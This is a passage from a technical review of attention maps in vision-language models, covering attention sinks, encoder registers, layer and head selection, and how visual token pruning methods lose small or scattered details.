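A head's score is the square root of the sum of the squared values in its contrastive map. In each layer, the program keeps the highest-scoring heads and averages their scores. It then selects the layer with the highest average.

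Zhu and colleagues measured the share of attention inside the box on RefCOCO+, a dataset in which each phrase describes one object in a photograph. The Qwen-VL version they tested accepts images of different sizes.

| Model | Original attention | Relative attention | Contrastive attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 24.99% | 27.29% | 38.44% |
| Qwen-VL | 24.53% | 30.27% | 34.81% |

Contrastive attention puts the most weight on the object, but more than 60% of its weight still falls outside the box. These shares can't be compared with the 2.4% on V* because they depend on the object's size. A share of 25% is 2.5 times chance if the box covers a tenth of the image, but no better than chance if it covers a quarter.

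The last column also combines several changes. Original and relative attention come from a fixed layer, while contrastive attention comes from a layer and heads selected for each question. The selected layer matched the fixed one in only 32.55% of cases. Setting negative values to zero empties part of the map, which can raise the share of attention inside the box without moving the peak.

An experiment on TextVQA helps separate these effects. With LLaVA-1.5, accuracy was 47.04 with ViCrop and 47.28 with contrastive attention from the same fixed layer. Selecting the layer for each question raised the accuracy of contrastive attention to 49.34. With Qwen-VL, the three figures were 62.60, 62.54 and 64.28. ViCrop and contrastive attention also crop differently, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the attention maps, but the gains from selecting the layer for each question are good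 evidence that doing so helps.

Zhu and colleagues argue that harder questions need deeper layers. On POPE, which only asks whether an object is present, LASER overwhelmingly selected layer 14, while on TextVQA and AOKVQA it selected later layers more often. However, the layer score measures only how much the question changes a layer's attention map. That change can be large even when attention moves to the wrong place, so the marked boxes are needed to check whether it moved to the right one.

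Selecting heads, as Kang and colleagues did with their three, is another way to avoid a noisy average. Zhu and colleagues object that a patch can draw strong, concentrated attention regardless of the question, so choosing heads by how much attention they give the image and how compact that attention is may favour heads that don't attend to anything relevant. Comparing each head's attention map with and without the question guards against this, but requires an extra run of the model.

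### Attending to one place and writing down another

Some models can locate an object by writing the coordinates of a box around it, which a program then uses to crop the image. The ConFoThinking paper used V* to compare these boxes with attention in Qwen3-VL-8B, which can call a zoom tool. It examined cases in which the final answer was wrong and the written box hardly overlapped the true one, with an intersection over union (the area the boxes share divided by the area they cover together) below 0.1.

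In the middle layers, average attention was higher inside the true box than inside the one the model wrote, but in the late layers it was lower. Pixel Reasoner, another model that writes coordinates, showed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the model finds the target, but its attention then moves away while it produces the coordinates.

That may be right for many of these cases, but a low overlap doesn't always mean the written box is in a different place. A box four times as wide and four times as high as the target can contain all of it and still have an intersection over union of 1/16, or 0.06. Its average attention would also be lower, because most of the box is background. The late shift towards the written box could also be a by-product of writing those coordinates rather than the cause of the error. Changing the late attention and checking whether the coordinates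 improve would distinguish the two.

### How little a rough location requires

In *InCue*, Wu and colleagues found that a random combination of the model's output scores could take the place of the entropy in the entropy-gradient method. The combination was

R = Σ r(y) z(y)

where z(y) is the model's output score for vocabulary entry y and r(y) is a random number that stays fixed. The result held both with LLaVA-1.5-7B on TextVQA and with LLaVA-1.6 on V*.

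The mathematics makes this less mysterious. If the random numbers are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length of R's gradient for visual token j is on average

Σ ‖∂z(y) / ∂eⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and eⱼ is the token's vector. This is the token's total influence on all the output scores. A patch that matters to the prediction is likely to have a large influence on some of them, so it stands out in almost any random mixture.

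The control removes the answer from the signal but not the question, because the model computes its output scores after processing the question. The control therefore doesn't show that localisation is independent of the question. Pairing each image with an unrelated question would test that.

The control does show that a successful crop is weak evidence that a map captures the model's reasons for its answer. A crop can succeed if the map peaks near the right place, even if the rest of the map is nearly uniform. When Wu and colleagues used the entire entropy-gradient map as a target for the model's attention, the attention spread out and the answers barely improved.

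Multiplying the attention and entropy-gradient maps patch by patch gives a sharper result, because a patch has to stand out in both. With 576 tokens on V*, 11.9% of the product's weight falls inside the boxes, compared with 2.4% for each map alone. The crop improves much less. The best half-size window contains the target for 83.2% of the questions with the product, compared with 78.5% with attention and 72.8% with the gradient.

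### Wrong place, partial coverage and diffuse attention

The broadest test is *VIGOR* (Chen, Li and Peng, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 images with 31,433 masks showing which pixels belong to concepts such as colours, materials, objects and actions. For each image, the researchers gave 26 models of 1 to 38 billion parameters the same caption and measured attention from each concept's word to the image. The caption names each concept, so the models don't have to work out from a question what to look for.

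InternVL3.5-14B had the best AP, at 31.2, compared with 5.8 for random maps. InternVL3.5-38B had the best pointing accuracy, at 38.7%, compared with 5.7% for random maps. Attention does far better than chance, but even in the best model the brightest point misses the concept more than 60% of the time.

Larger models are not consistently better at attending to the right region. Qwen3-VL scores an AP of 28.3 with 4 billion parameters, 26.3 with 8 billion and 28.8 with 32 billion. Across the models, AP peaks in the middle to late layers and drops sharply near the end.

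Training a model to give better locations in its output hardly changes these scores. Three such methods each raised AP by only 0.2 points in Qwen2.5-VL models. This fits the mismatch between attention and written coordinates, since a model can apparently improve its coordinates without much change in its attention.

The masks are imperfect. Automatic tools produced 13,395 of them, and human raters approved of them in 82.6% of ratings on a sample of 500. Some of the masks, especially for colours and edges, come from the attention maps of other vision-language models. This could inflate the scores for those concepts, because the benchmark then partly compares one model's attention with another's.

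Chen and colleagues describe three kinds of error and give examples, but they don't count how often each occurs. In the first, the model attends to the wrong place, often one near or related to the target. For a small part such as a belt, it may attend to the right person but not to the belt. A crop around the attended region can still include the target if it is large enough.

In the second, attention covers only part of the region, so the model may attend to just one part of a mirror or towel. This may be enough to name the object, but not to answer a question about its full extent. Chen and colleagues measured the share of each mask where the attention map was at least half as bright as at its brightest point. For scene concepts, which include actions and spatial relations, the share was less than 5%. This threshold is strict, however, because a single very bright patch anywhere in the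 image pushes most of the region below it.

In the third case, attention spreads over much of the image. This is a particular problem for actions and relations, because the evidence for them involves several objects. For "sitting", the evidence is the position of a person's body relative to a seat, and a map that highlights everything prominent in the room doesn't separate that from unused furniture.

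## Why do irrelevant patches sometimes receive the most attention?

Some of the brightest patches on an attention map have nothing to do with the question. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang and colleagues plotted LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention from individual words to the patches of an image. The same few unrelated patches were bright for "knife", "cup" and other words in the instructions and the answer. A crop centred on one of these patches could miss both the knife and the cup.

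These patches are attention sinks, tokens that receive high attention regardless of the question but contribute little to the answer. Attention sinks also occur in text-only language models, where their purpose is easier to see.

### Attention with nowhere useful to go

The weights in an attention head must sum to 1, even when no token contains anything useful to that head. For example, a head that connects adjectives to their nouns would have nothing to connect when the current token is a full stop. Spreading the weight evenly would add an average of all the value vectors to the hidden state, which could disturb the information already there.

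An attention sink lets a head pass on almost nothing, because the sink's key matches almost any query and its value vector is close to zero. If the sink has a score of 10 and 600 other tokens each have a score of 0, softmax gives the sink a weight of 22,026 / (22,026 + 600), or about 97%, where 22,026 is e^10.

According to *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025), Xiao and colleagues found that language models give excessive attention to certain tokens, which they named attention sinks. The usual sink is the marker at the start of the text, which every later token can attend to, but full stops and line breaks can also become sinks. BERT's separator tokens, which receive large attention weights and have short value vectors, also fit this description.

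### Background patches that store information about the whole image

Vision encoders have a similar problem, but their sinks hold more information. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that about 2% of the patches in DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without labels, had vectors roughly ten times as long as the others. These patches looked very similar to their immediate neighbours and often lay in plain background such as sky.

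To find out what the long vectors contained, the researchers trained some linear probes to recover a patch's position or pixels from its token, and others to classify the whole image from one randomly chosen token.

| Test | Ordinary token | Long-vector token |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch, reconstruction error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet classes, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% |
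| Aircraft types, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% |
| Car models, accuracy | 10.8% | 85.2% |

The long-vector tokens contained less information about their own patches and far more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the encoder learns to recognise redundant patches, discard their local content and use their tokens to store global information.

They tested this by training encoders with registers, which are extra tokens that don't represent any part of the image. If the encoder overwrites patches only because it needs storage space, registers should make that unnecessary. With registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patches in DINOv2 and in two encoders trained by other methods. A single register was enough to remove the visible artefacts in DINOv2.

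Size and training length matter as well. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest developed long-vector patches. In the largest, which has 40 layers, they emerged around layer 15 and only after a third of the training. The older DINO encoder doesn't have them, but OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, does.

Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *CAR*, measured how concentrated attention becomes in the vision encoder of InternVL3.5-8B. For each layer, they added up the attention each patch received from all tokens and calculated the share that went to the top 1% of patches. This encoder has a class token, an extra token that collects information about the whole image.

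| Encoder layers | Top 1% of patches' share of patch attention | Class token's share of all attention |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 2.4% to 6.3% | 3.3% to 7.1% |
| 12 | 6.7% | 13.8% |
| 13 to 15 | 12.2% to 13.5% | 17.4% to 22.8% |
| 16 to 23 | 17.9% to 26.8% | 31.2% to 38.8% |

In the last eight layers, the 1% of patches with the most attention receive 18 to 27 times as much as they would if attention were spread evenly. The class token also draws more and more attention, but it doesn't prevent this concentration.

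This concentration makes attention in late encoder layers a poor guide to which patches are important. When Jiang and colleagues used attention from different encoder layers to choose which visual tokens to keep, InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy began to decline at about the layer where attention started to concentrate. Layer 10 worked best for answering questions and layer 12 for locating objects. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose CLIP encoder also has sinks in its late layers, layer 9 worked best.

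### Sinks that form inside the language model

The patches that stayed bright for both "knife" and "cup" were sinks of the language model. Kang and colleagues reasoned that if a patch is bright for every word, the cause must lie in the patch's hidden state. They found that the hidden states of these patches have extreme values in the same few dimensions, or positions in the vector, which in LLaVA-1.5-7B are 1415 and 2533. The start-of-text marker has extreme values in the same two dimensions, and so do sinks in LLaMA-2, the text-only model from which LLaVA-1.5's language model derives.

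To measure how extreme the values are, they compare the larger of the two with the typical size of the numbers in the vector:

φ(x) = max(|x₁₄₁₅|, |x₂₅₃₃|) / √((1/D) Σ x_d²)

Here x is the hidden state, D is its number of dimensions and the denominator is the root mean square of all its entries. If the root mean square is 0.5, an entry of 15 in dimension 1415 gives a φ of 30, while an entry of 1 gives a φ of 2.

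On 100 questions from the MME benchmark, the patches with high attention fell into two clearly distinct groups, one with low φ and one with high φ. A threshold of φ = 20 separates them, and the method treats every token at or above it as a sink. The plot doesn't compare the groups with marked evidence regions. The claim that the high-φ patches are irrelevant is based on example images and on tests of what those patches contribute.

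The dimensions with extreme values depend on the language model. They are 2100 and 4743 in LLaVA-1.5-13B, and 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the extreme values first appear in layer 2, and the sinks persist until the last layer.

A visual token's location is a much weaker clue than φ to whether it is a sink. Most sinks are in the background, largely because most visual tokens are. In photographs from Pascal-VOC, the background contained 90.5% of the sinks and 82.9% of all visual tokens. On MS-COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

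### What happens when the model can't use them

Kang and colleagues then blocked attention from all text tokens to the visual sinks in LLaVA-1.5-7B by setting the scores to minus infinity before calculating the weights. Accuracy on POPE hardly changed, but it dropped significantly when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen visual tokens.

The random comparison is hard to interpret because the program drew new random tokens at every layer. With eight tokens per layer, the paper's example, this would block about 200 different patches over 32 layers, while the sinks would be roughly the same eight throughout. A fairer control would block the same random patches in every layer. The drop is also surprising because when Neo and colleagues replaced 40 random tokens in LLaVA-1.5, the model lost only 2% of its correct object mentions. The finding that blocking the sinks does little harm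 doesn't depend on this comparison, although POPE only tests whether the model notices objects.

A second measurement supports the masking result. For each visual token, the researchers calculated the length of the attention-weighted vector it adds to a text token's hidden state. Sinks added much less than the average visual token despite their high attention weights. This is case C from the toy example, in which the brightest patch has a value vector of zero.

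### Why the two kinds of sink need separate treatment

A patch of empty sky can be bright in the heatmap for two reasons. It may be an attention sink that formed in the language model, in which case the model takes almost no information from it. Or the encoder may have stored information about the whole image there, and the model may be using it. In that case, the heatmap shows where the information is stored, not where the corresponding object is.

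Sinks in the encoder can be essential to its output. In *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) removed about 90% of the patches partway through an encoder and checked whether an image classifier still made the same prediction. When they removed the patches at block 6 of SigLIP 2, the prediction stayed the same in 8.7% of trials. Also keeping the five patches with the longest vectors raised this to 36.6%, while keeping five random ones instead raised it only to 11.7%. SigLIP encoders are common in vision-language models such as PaliGemma and LLaVA-OneVision, but this experiment tested only the encoder with a classifier, and under far harsher conditions than normal use.

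Wyatt and colleagues suggest that some of SigLIP 2's patches become sinks because the model has no class token or registers. That can't fully explain why patches become sinks, since DINOv2 and InternVL3.5's encoder both have a class token and still overload some of their patches.

It is unclear how often the two kinds of sink are the same patches, though marking both kinds on the same images would show this. The shared dimensions are good evidence that LLaVA-1.5 inherited the mechanism from its language model, but they don't explain why particular patches become sinks. A long vector from the encoder might be the cause, but Kang and colleagues leave the question of how patches become sinks to future work.

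### Giving the attention to other patches

If visual sinks contribute so little, the attention they receive might be more useful elsewhere in the image. Kang and colleagues propose a method that moves it there while the model answers, without further training.

The method first picks attention heads that gather information from the image. A head must give at least 20% of its total attention to the visual tokens, and most of that (at least 80% for general questions) must go to patches that aren't sinks. In the chosen heads, the method takes 60% of the weight of every sink, including sinks in the text, and divides it among the non-sink patches in proportion to their existing weights.

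Suppose a head has these weights:

| Tokens | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Text sinks | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Visual sinks | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Other visual tokens | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Other text tokens | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The head qualifies because 0.25 of the 0.30 of attention on the image, or 83%, goes to patches that aren't sinks. The program then moves 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 to those patches, which makes each of their weights 2.32 times as large. Their ranking doesn't change, so if the head attended more to the wrong sign than to the right one, it still does.

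The table shows the percent accuracy with and without redistribution. VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

| Benchmark | LLaVA-1.5-7B | With redistribution | Qwen2-VL-7B | With redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 58.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| GQA | 62.0 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| VizWiz | 50.0 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 67.7 |
| POPE | 84.8 | 85.9 | 87.5 | 88.2 |

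The gains are consistent but mostly small. The researchers chose the settings on a random tenth of the questions in some of the benchmarks, which may inflate the results slightly. On TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 gains 0.4 points, compared with about 7 from a relative-attention crop in the ViCrop paper. The two papers use different baselines, but a gap this large makes sense because only the crop restores detail lost in resizing.

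When the program redistributed attention in every head instead of only the selected ones, LLaVA-1.5-7B could no longer produce answers and scored 0 on all three benchmarks tested. This fits the idea that sinks let a head do nothing, since heads with no use for the image now had to gather information from it. A sink may therefore be necessary for the model to work even if it contributes almost nothing to the answer.

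### What each remedy leaves uncorrected

Someone who only wants a better heatmap or crop has less drastic options. These differ in what they require and in whether they change the model's answer directly or only the map.

| Remedy | What it requires | Does it change the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative attention | A second run with a generic instruction | No |
| Filtering by sink dimension | Hidden states and the right dimensions for the language model | No |
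| Removing isolated peaks | Only the attention map | No |
| Registers | Retraining the encoder or editing its activations | Yes |

Relative attention works well for a sink whose weight is the same for both prompts, because the sink then scores only 1. But a sink absorbs the attention that a head doesn't place elsewhere, and that amount can vary between prompts. If a head gathers a lot of information for a general description and little for the question, the sink's weight could rise from 0.020 to 0.050, giving it a score of 2.5 and making it look relevant. Contrastive attention, which subtracts the maps, would give the sink 0.030, three times as much as a patch that rose from 0.002 to 0.012.

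Filtering by sink dimension doesn't have this problem, because φ doesn't depend on the question. It removes the language model's sinks but leaves any encoder sinks without extreme values in those dimensions. It can also delete evidence. On Pascal-VOC, 9.5% of the sinks lay on labelled objects, and the true share of useful patches may be higher because the dataset treats some objects, such as street signs, as background.

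A filter for isolated peaks removes any patch that receives much more attention than its neighbours. It is simple and doesn't need the hidden states, but it misses sinks that lie side by side. It also can't distinguish a sink from a very small object. When LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a photograph 3,000 pixels wide, a sign 100 pixels across can fit into one patch, so the filter may remove the kind of detail for which cropping is most useful.

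Registers address encoder sinks where they form, but sinks in the language model would probably remain because their extreme values arise in that model's own early layers. Retraining an encoder also takes a lot of compute. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* offers an alternative that edits the neurons responsible for the long vectors. In the SigLIP 2 experiment, Wyatt and colleagues used this approach to move the extreme activations into an added token, which they always kept when removing patches. The classifier then kept its prediction in 30.9% of trials, compared with 8.7% when the added token was empty. The edit had little effect when they removed patches at block 3, because the sinks usually form at block 6 or later.

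Whether an encoder needs registers also depends on how one identifies outlier vectors. Darcet and colleagues chose a cutoff by eye, at a vector length of 150 for DINOv2, and note that it can vary between models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) compares several architectures and labels the longest 2% of vectors as outliers. A fixed percentage is easier to apply to a new model, but it finds outliers even when all the vectors are about the same length.

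Even when registers smooth the attention maps, they don't always improve localisation. Darcet and colleagues ran LOST, a method that finds objects without labels, on features from encoders with and without registers. On Pascal-VOC 2007, adding registers raised LOST's score from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but lowered it from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP is the closer comparison for LLaVA-1.5, whose encoder is a version of CLIP.

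## What decisive details do low-attention patches still hold?

Discarding the patches with the least attention shows whether the model needed them. If the answer stays the same, the model could do without them, perhaps because other patches contain the same information. If a correct answer becomes wrong, the discarded patches may have contained a decisive detail. Researchers already run this experiment because discarding visual tokens, known as token pruning, makes models faster. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) cut LLaVA-NeXT-7B's input from 2,880 visual tokens to 160, which reduced the time to process it from 218 to 27.8 milliseconds (*Representation Dynamics Reveal Semantic Saliency and Similarity for Visual Token Pruning*).

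### A cut through the ranking

FastV, an early pruning method introduced in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024), ranks patches by the language model's own attention. According to *RI-Prune* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), it adds up the attention each visual token receives from the non-visual tokens at an early layer.

1. The first two layers process all 576 visual tokens.
2. The program totals the attention that each visual token receives from the non-visual tokens.
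3. It keeps the 288 tokens with the highest totals and discards the rest.
4. The remaining layers process only those 288.

Later layers can't attend to patches that were cut for ranking low at layer 2. This is a serious restriction because attention usually locates the relevant region most accurately in the middle layers.

Heavier pruning can remove a small object entirely, even if its patches received almost as much attention as one that was kept. An object that covers 0.5% of a 576-patch image fills about three patches. Suppose the program keeps the 64 tokens with the most attention, the patch in 64th place has a weight of 0.0031, and the object's three patches rank 65th to 67th with 0.0030 each. The program then discards all three. Attention sinks make this more likely by taking up some of the 64 places.

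A random choice of 64 patches would keep at least one of the three about 30% of the time, but all three only about once in 760 draws. It would keep about 13 patches of an object covering a fifth of the image. Random pruning can therefore do well on questions about large objects and still lose small ones.

Li and colleagues compare several methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B, keeping 64 of the 576 image tokens. VisionZip ranks patches by attention inside the vision encoder, without using the question, and merges similar tokens. DivPrune chooses tokens whose vectors differ as much as possible, without using attention.

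| Benchmark | All tokens | FastV | VisionZip | DivPrune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 61.9 | 46.1 | 55.1 | 57.6 |
| POPE | 85.9 | 48.0 | 77.0 | 85.6 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 | 47.8 | 55.5 | 55.5 |
| ScienceQA | 69.5 | 51.1 | 69.0 | 68.3 |
| VizWiz | 54.3 | 50.8 | 54.8 | 57.5 |
| Average share of the original score, nine benchmarks | 100% | 75.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |

The POPE scores here are F1 scores, which combine the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it finds. If 95% of its "yes" answers were right, an F1 of 48 would mean that it found only about a third of the objects. DivPrune keeps the same number of tokens and its POPE score barely drops, so FastV must be discarding patches that the model could have used.

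FastV uses attention from an early layer. VisionZip uses attention from the encoder and does much better, so these results don't show that every attention map works poorly.

### How an average hides the loss

Most benchmark questions are about things that fill many patches. Suppose a benchmark has 900 questions about large objects and 100 about small details. Without pruning, a model correctly answers 630 of the large-object questions and 60 of the small-detail questions. With pruning, it answers 625 and 20. It retains 93% of its original score, but its accuracy on small details has fallen from 60% to 20%.

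Gains on some benchmarks can also offset losses on others in the average. In the table, DivPrune's VizWiz score is 106% of the original, which partly makes up for its drop on GQA. VizWiz includes questions that can't be answered from the photograph, and a model with less visual information may be more likely to label them unanswerable. That would raise its score without preserving any more detail.

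In *Bifocal*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much larger losses when they grouped benchmarks by ability. With a third of the visual tokens, three of the ten methods they tested on LLaVA-1.5-7B retained 93.9% to 98.1% of performance on general questions, but only 9.5% to 14.0% on grounding, in which the model writes the coordinates of the object that a phrase describes. Even random selection retained most of the general performance, so a high score on general benchmarks is weak evidence that a method keeps the right patches.

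Yin and colleagues also compared two simple ways to rank patches, each keeping a quarter of the tokens. One ranked patches by the encoder's attention, and the other by their similarity to the words of the question. The two methods kept largely different patches. Ranking by attention worked better for reading text and documents, while ranking by similarity to the question worked better for grounding. A patch that matters for one task can therefore rank low in a map that works well for another.

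### Missing details or a broken layout?

A wrong answer after pruning doesn't prove that the discarded patches contained the missing detail, because pruning also leaves gaps in the grid, and the model may use the full layout to judge where things are. Yin and colleagues separated these effects on RefCOCO, a grounding benchmark. In each pruned version, the model received 144 tokens instead of 576. An answer counted as correct if its box and the true box had an intersection over union of at least 0.5.

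| Visual tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 576 patches | 64.5 |
| 144 patches from the object's box | 39.1 |
| 80 patches, plus 64 random patches | 54.5 |
| 80 patches, plus 64 spread-out tokens with the same whole-image average | 56.6 |
| 80 patches, plus 64 spread-out tokens that each average their own area | 63.0 |

Keeping only patches from the correct region gives the worst result. Adding tokens across the image helps even when they all contain the same average, and so hold no information about any particular place. This gain must come from the layout or from a general summary of the image. Accuracy rises by another 6.4 points when each token summarises its own area instead, so the rest of the image also contributes local content.

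Grounding depends especially on layout because the answer is a set of coordinates. The gaps left by pruning may matter less for a question about the colour of a sign, but researchers still need to control for them before attributing a failure to one lost detail.

### Measuring the contribution of each token

Lee and colleagues measure contribution directly in questions about several images. They use the model's logit for the correct option in a multiple-choice question, which is its raw output score before conversion into a probability. To mask a visual token, they replace its vector with zeros but keep its position. Each token k then gets two scores:

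Leave-One-In = logit with only token k − logit with no visual tokens

Leave-One-Deletion = logit with all visual tokens − logit with all except token k

Leave-One-In measures what a token contributes alone, and Leave-One-Deletion measures what the model loses without it. A toy example with two patches shows why both measures are useful. The correct option has a logit of 2 with no visual tokens and 6 with both patches.

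| Situation | Logit with either patch alone | Leave-One-In | Leave-One-Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both patches show the same word | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| The answer requires comparing the patches | 2 | 0 | 4 |

When two patches contain the same word, deleting either one changes nothing because the other still has it. But deleting either patch removes the answer if the model needs both, since neither helps alone.

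The researchers add up these scores over the tokens that each method keeps and compare the total with that of a random selection of the same size. When the methods keep 4.6% of the tokens, FastV and VisionZip do only slightly better than random selection. RI-Prune, which Lee and colleagues propose, does much better. It favours tokens that match the question, resemble something in another image or represent a less common part of their own image.

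The totals are an imperfect measure of useful information. In the first toy situation, keeping both copies of the word gives a Leave-One-In total of 8, although one copy is enough. The scores also measure only the correct option's logit, so a token that raises that logit by 1 and a wrong option's by 2 looks helpful even though it pushes the model towards the wrong answer.

Attention has a clearer advantage in accuracy. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average score over four benchmarks with several images per question is 40.1 with random selection, 44.9 with FastV, 46.8 with VisionZip and 50.7 with RI-Prune, compared with 63.1 without pruning. The two attention methods, FastV and VisionZip, therefore beat random selection but still lose more than 16 points.

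One cause arises only when the input contains several images. Lee and colleagues found that the first and last images receive more attention than those in the middle, whatever they contain. As the number of images grows, attention also spreads more evenly across them, which makes it less useful for choosing between them. Giving each image its own share of the token budget raises RI-Prune's accuracy from 48.8 to 50.7.

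The comparison also puts FastV at a disadvantage, because Lee and colleagues match the methods by their average number of tokens per layer. In a 32-layer model with an average of 64 tokens per layer, keeping all 576 tokens in two layers accounts for 36 of that 64. That leaves about 30 tokens for each of the other layers, whereas a method that prunes before the language model can keep 64 in every layer.

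VisionZip's weakness doesn't appear on every model either. On LLaVA-OneVision-7B with 1,700 tokens, it scores 45.7 and RI-Prune 45.4, while FastV scores only 33.8.

### When the highest-ranked patches repeat each other

An attention ranking scores each patch separately, so many of the top-ranked patches can show the same content. If ten patches of a red shirt all have high weights, the tenth probably adds little, but it still ranks above a lower-weight patch that shows a small object elsewhere in the image.

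Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Collapses*, measured this tendency in LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder. They found the tokens with the most similar vectors to each token and checked how much the attention scores varied within that group. Their consistency score is

C = 1 − σ_local / σ_global

where σ_local is the average standard deviation of attention within these groups and σ_global is the standard deviation over the whole image. If σ_local is 0.002 and σ_global is 0.010, C is 0.8, so similar tokens have much more similar attention scores than tokens in general. C was low in the early layers and rose markedly with depth. A ranking from a late layer is therefore likely to take or reject similar patches together.

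However, patches with similar vectors can differ in detail. For example, two patches of small lettering may contain different letters, and C doesn't distinguish this pair from two patches of plain shirt.

In *AgilePruner*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects what a model reports. They had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe photographs and compared the objects it mentioned with those in the pictures. Attention here is from the encoder's class token to each patch, so it doesn't depend on the question.

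| Tokens kept | Descriptions with an invented object | Invented share of mentioned objects | Real objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 51.0% | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| Highest attention (FasterVLM) | 45.4% | 13.5% | 69.3% |
| Most diverse (DivPrune) | 57.4% | 18.0% | 76.4% |
| Half by each rule | 46.2% | 14.5% | 73.7% |

Selecting patches by attention lowers recall of real objects by 9.4 points, compared with 2.3 for selecting by diversity. The patches that attention ranks low must therefore contain information about some of those objects. However, selecting by diversity leads the model to invent more objects than it does with the full image, perhaps because isolated patches are easy to misidentify.

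The advantage of attention is partly that the model mentions fewer objects, both real and invented. Fewer descriptions contain an invented object than when the model is given the full image, but the invented share of all mentioned objects hardly changes.

Selecting patches by attention also works better on ScienceQA and on simple images, where a few patches contain most of the evidence, while selecting for diversity works better on POPE and on complex scenes with evidence in many places. Baek and colleagues improved existing methods that combine the two by adapting the balance to each image.

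### Questions with evidence in several places

The number of places that matter depends on the question as well as the image. These examples show what a narrow selection can miss.

| Type of question | Example | Evidence outside the brightest area |
|---|---|---|
| Count | How many cyclists are there? | The small cyclists at the back |
| Relation | What is to the left of the lamp? | The second object and its position |
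| Comparison | Are the shorts and shoes the same colour? | Whichever item received less attention |
| Absence | Is there no dog in the room? | Every other place where a dog could be |
| Whole scene | What is the weather like? | Wet ground as well as an umbrella |
| Qualifying text | May I park here on Sunday? | A small plate reading "Monday to Friday" |

Counting is hard because one missing object makes the answer wrong. If each of six cyclists independently has a 90% chance of remaining after low-attention patches are removed, all six remain only 53% of the time. It is even harder to establish from a few patches that an image contains no dog, because no single patch can show that. The model may also read "No parking" on the sign correctly and still give the wrong answer if the patches showing the plate beneath it are removed.

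Li and colleagues give two examples of such failures on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, pruned to a target of 11.1% of the visual tokens. In a kitchen image, the bananas fill a small area under the microwave, and few of the kept patches cover them. The pruned model answers "none" instead of "bananas". In a tennis photograph, it wrongly says that a player's shorts and shoes are the same colour, although parts of both remain. The full model answers both questions correctly.

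The method in these examples selects patches using changes in their vectors inside the encoder, combined with their similarity to the question, rather than by attention. It also spreads the selection over groups of patches. The failures therefore show how little a small token budget can hold, even with a method designed to keep varied content. The tennis example also shows that keeping some patches from each object may not be enough to compare the objects.

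*Focus-Scan-Refine* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adjusts its selection of patches to the question. With a limit of 32 tokens, it uses 9 for the most relevant patches when the question is whether an object is present, and 15 when the question is about the weather in a scene with an umbrella and wet ground. It uses the rest for patches that differ most from those already chosen.

### Evidence outside the object

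Even naming a single object can depend on patches outside it. Wyatt and colleagues measured this with their image classifiers by removing a different random 90% of the patches in each of 1,000 trials per image. They defined a patch's impact as the average probability of the original class when they kept the patch, minus the average when they removed it. They tested SigLIP 2 and several other vision encoders.

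They then divided the share of the positive impact that fell outside the object's box by the share of the image outside it. A score of 1 means the impact is spread evenly over the image, and lower scores mean it is more concentrated on the object. SigLIP 2 scored 0.94 when they pruned before the first block and 0.89 when they pruned before block 9. The other encoders scored between 0.29 and 0.38.

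SigLIP 2's evidence is therefore hardly concentrated on the object, but whether most of it lies outside the box depends on the box's size. If the box covers 40% of the image, a score of 0.94 means that 56% of the impact (0.94 × 60%) falls outside it. If the box covers half the image, 47% does.

Much of this pattern comes from sinks. Always keeping the five patches with the longest vectors lowered the score at block 6 from 0.95 to 0.36, close to the other encoders' scores. With the sinks protected, the remaining patches that had an impact were mostly on the object.

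The experiment shows that a background patch can affect a classifier's prediction even when it contains no part of the object, so cutting away everything outside the box may remove information that affects the prediction. Because the experiment measures token impact in a classifier, not attention in a vision-language model, it can't show that SigLIP 2 gives the object too little attention.

### Much of the image is still expendable

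Many patches add little. When Li and colleagues kept a random 11.1% of the tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model retained 90.0% of its original performance, averaged over four benchmarks. Ranking patches only by their similarity to the words of the question was worse than random selection, at 86.7%. Li and colleagues' full method retained 94.1%.

Pruning LLaVA-NeXT-7B's image tokens from 2,880 to 160 slightly raised its F1 score on POPE, from 86.4 to 87.1. The model evidently didn't need the other tokens to detect most of the objects in that benchmark. Neighbouring patches often show the same surface, and the encoder has already mixed information between them, so one patch can represent several.

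The method in *When Attention Collapses* first chooses patches with dissimilar vectors, then at layer 16 removes the two-thirds of them that receive the least attention from the last text token. It retains 98.0% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's average performance with an average of 64 tokens per layer, and 96.0% with 32. Attention apparently works well enough for choosing which patches to remove once the selection is varied and the model has reached a middle layer.

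Pruning at layer 16 is an easier test than pruning at layer 2 because the question tokens have already absorbed much of the visual information by then. Discarding a patch doesn't remove the information they absorbed from it. If the model still answers correctly after late pruning, the discarded patch was no longer necessary, but the model may have used it in earlier layers.

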